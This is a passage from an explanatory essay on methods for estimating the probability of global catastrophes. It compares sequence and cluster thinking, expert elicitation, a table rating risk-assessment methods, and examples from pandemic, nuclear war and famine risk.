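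He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A careful sequence thinker halves her estimate for vaccines twice, to allow for errors and poor management. She cuts her estimate for space research by 95%, then 75%, 80% and 95%, because she is much less sure of it. This leaves a quarter of the original estimate for vaccines and one part in 8,000 of the estimate for space research. Space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the one for vaccines, which is easy to reach if she counts everyone who might ever live on other planets. A cluster thinker would treat that calculation as one point in favour of space research, but would probably choose the vaccines.

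Karnofsky argues that cluster thinking leads to better decisions. A single missing step or badly wrong number can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and the errors usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. Successful forecasting systems combine several models and do not let one dominate. If one model's result differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the system's designers would suspect a programming error. He also gives the example of a drunk person faced with a clever argument for jumping from a height. A firm rule against strange and dangerous actions would be safer than trying to adjust the argument for drunkenness, because the adjustments would come from the same drunk mind.

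The weakness of this approach is that a low-data catastrophe will nearly always look strange and uncertain. A cluster thinker in the food ministry would note that harvests have not collapsed in sixty years, most experts are not worried and neighbouring countries have no reserve. The only perspective in favour of building one would be a speculative calculation, which would get little weight whether a famine would kill a thousand people or half the population. The other perspectives are also less independent than they look, since the experts may be calm and the neighbours may have no reserve for the same reason, that such a famine has never happened.

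Trusting what seems normal has misled Karnofsky. He once dismissed arguments about the most worrying global catastrophes as naive chains of logic, but later decided that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions to criticism, produces unconventional ideas and builds understanding that still works in unfamiliar situations. He uses it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. But he doubts that sequence thinking is less biased. When the important numbers are guesses, the model also depends mostly on intuition, and the person building it can often reach whatever conclusion they like.

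Ord and colleagues also warn against trusting tiny calculated risks, but they include the chance of a flaw in the equation, which is sequence thinking. A cluster thinker would be as reluctant to trust a calculated risk of 90% as a tiny one.

### Rating the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of catastrophe. Nearly half of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model or data, and this included every source on AI. They rated ten methods on rigour, the handling of uncertainty, ease of use by small research groups, and usefulness for policy. These are seven of the ten:

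| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | high | high | very low | high |
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Surveys of experts | medium | low | medium | low |
| Weighted panels, such as Cooke's | low to medium | low | low | low |
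| Delphi and similar procedures | medium to high | medium | low | medium |

No method is best on every criterion, and the best ones overall are the hardest to use. Beard and colleagues recommend much wider use of Delphi and related methods, especially for AI, where most estimates came from simple surveys. Their low rating for weighted panels reflects the difficulty of calibrating experts on extinction, though it may surprise readers who know Cooke's results. The ratings are themselves informal expert judgements, so they summarise three researchers' experience and do not test the methods.

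People who use the same explicit model can still reach very different estimates. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, using a simple model that multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, but a reader can compare the inputs and see where the difference arose.

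How precise an estimate a government needs depends on how it will use it. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) points out that an insurer needs an accurate probability, while a government setting priorities may need to know only which of two disasters is more likely. Rowe and Beard also warn that officials misread wide ranges. One study put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. An official might take the middle of that range as the estimate, or ignore the risk because so little is known about it. Rowe and Beard argue that the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention.

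A Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory study edited by Scouras examines four ways of assessing the likelihood of nuclear war: historical cases, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment (which includes fault trees and event trees) and the theory of complex systems. Scouras considers the existing estimates doubtful because they come from intuition or very simple analyses. He asks whether using the four methods together could produce insights useful for policy, but does not promise a precise figure. He also objects to multiplying the likelihood of a nuclear attack by its consequences, because a remote chance of war between great powers and a higher chance of a single terrorist bomb might give the same product but call for different policies.

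Someone still has to combine the results of the different methods. The researchers Tonn and Stiefel suggest giving them all to a panel of experts and asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues fear that this would blend different perspectives into one and lose what each contributes.

### Where judgement enters

Every stage of scenario analysis uses expert judgement, from choosing the factors to estimating the probability of each premise. An official who chooses a chain of reasoning over an expert's opinion therefore asks experts several narrow questions instead of one broad one. The experiments on decomposition showed that this helps if the experts know more about the parts than about the whole.

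Narrow questions can also get answers from experts who would refuse the broad one. David Manheim, whose unpublished work Beard and colleagues describe, asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many rejected the idea. He explained that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not be. When he then asked what properties such a disease would need, they gave useful answers and broadly agreed, but would not let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

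One expert still called the event impossible, but now gave a reason: public health services would always respond well enough to stop it. Other people can check that premise against outbreaks in which the response was late or failed.

Analysts can also use judgement to check a finished chain. Suppose the food analysts' chain gives a 15% chance of an export ban after a collapsed harvest, and the retired negotiator still says 80%. They should ask him which premise he would change. He might accept every number but say they have left out a route to a ban, because in his experience governments ban exports as soon as a neighbour does, without waiting for riots. The analysts can then add copying as a separate route and look up how often one country's export ban has led others to follow.
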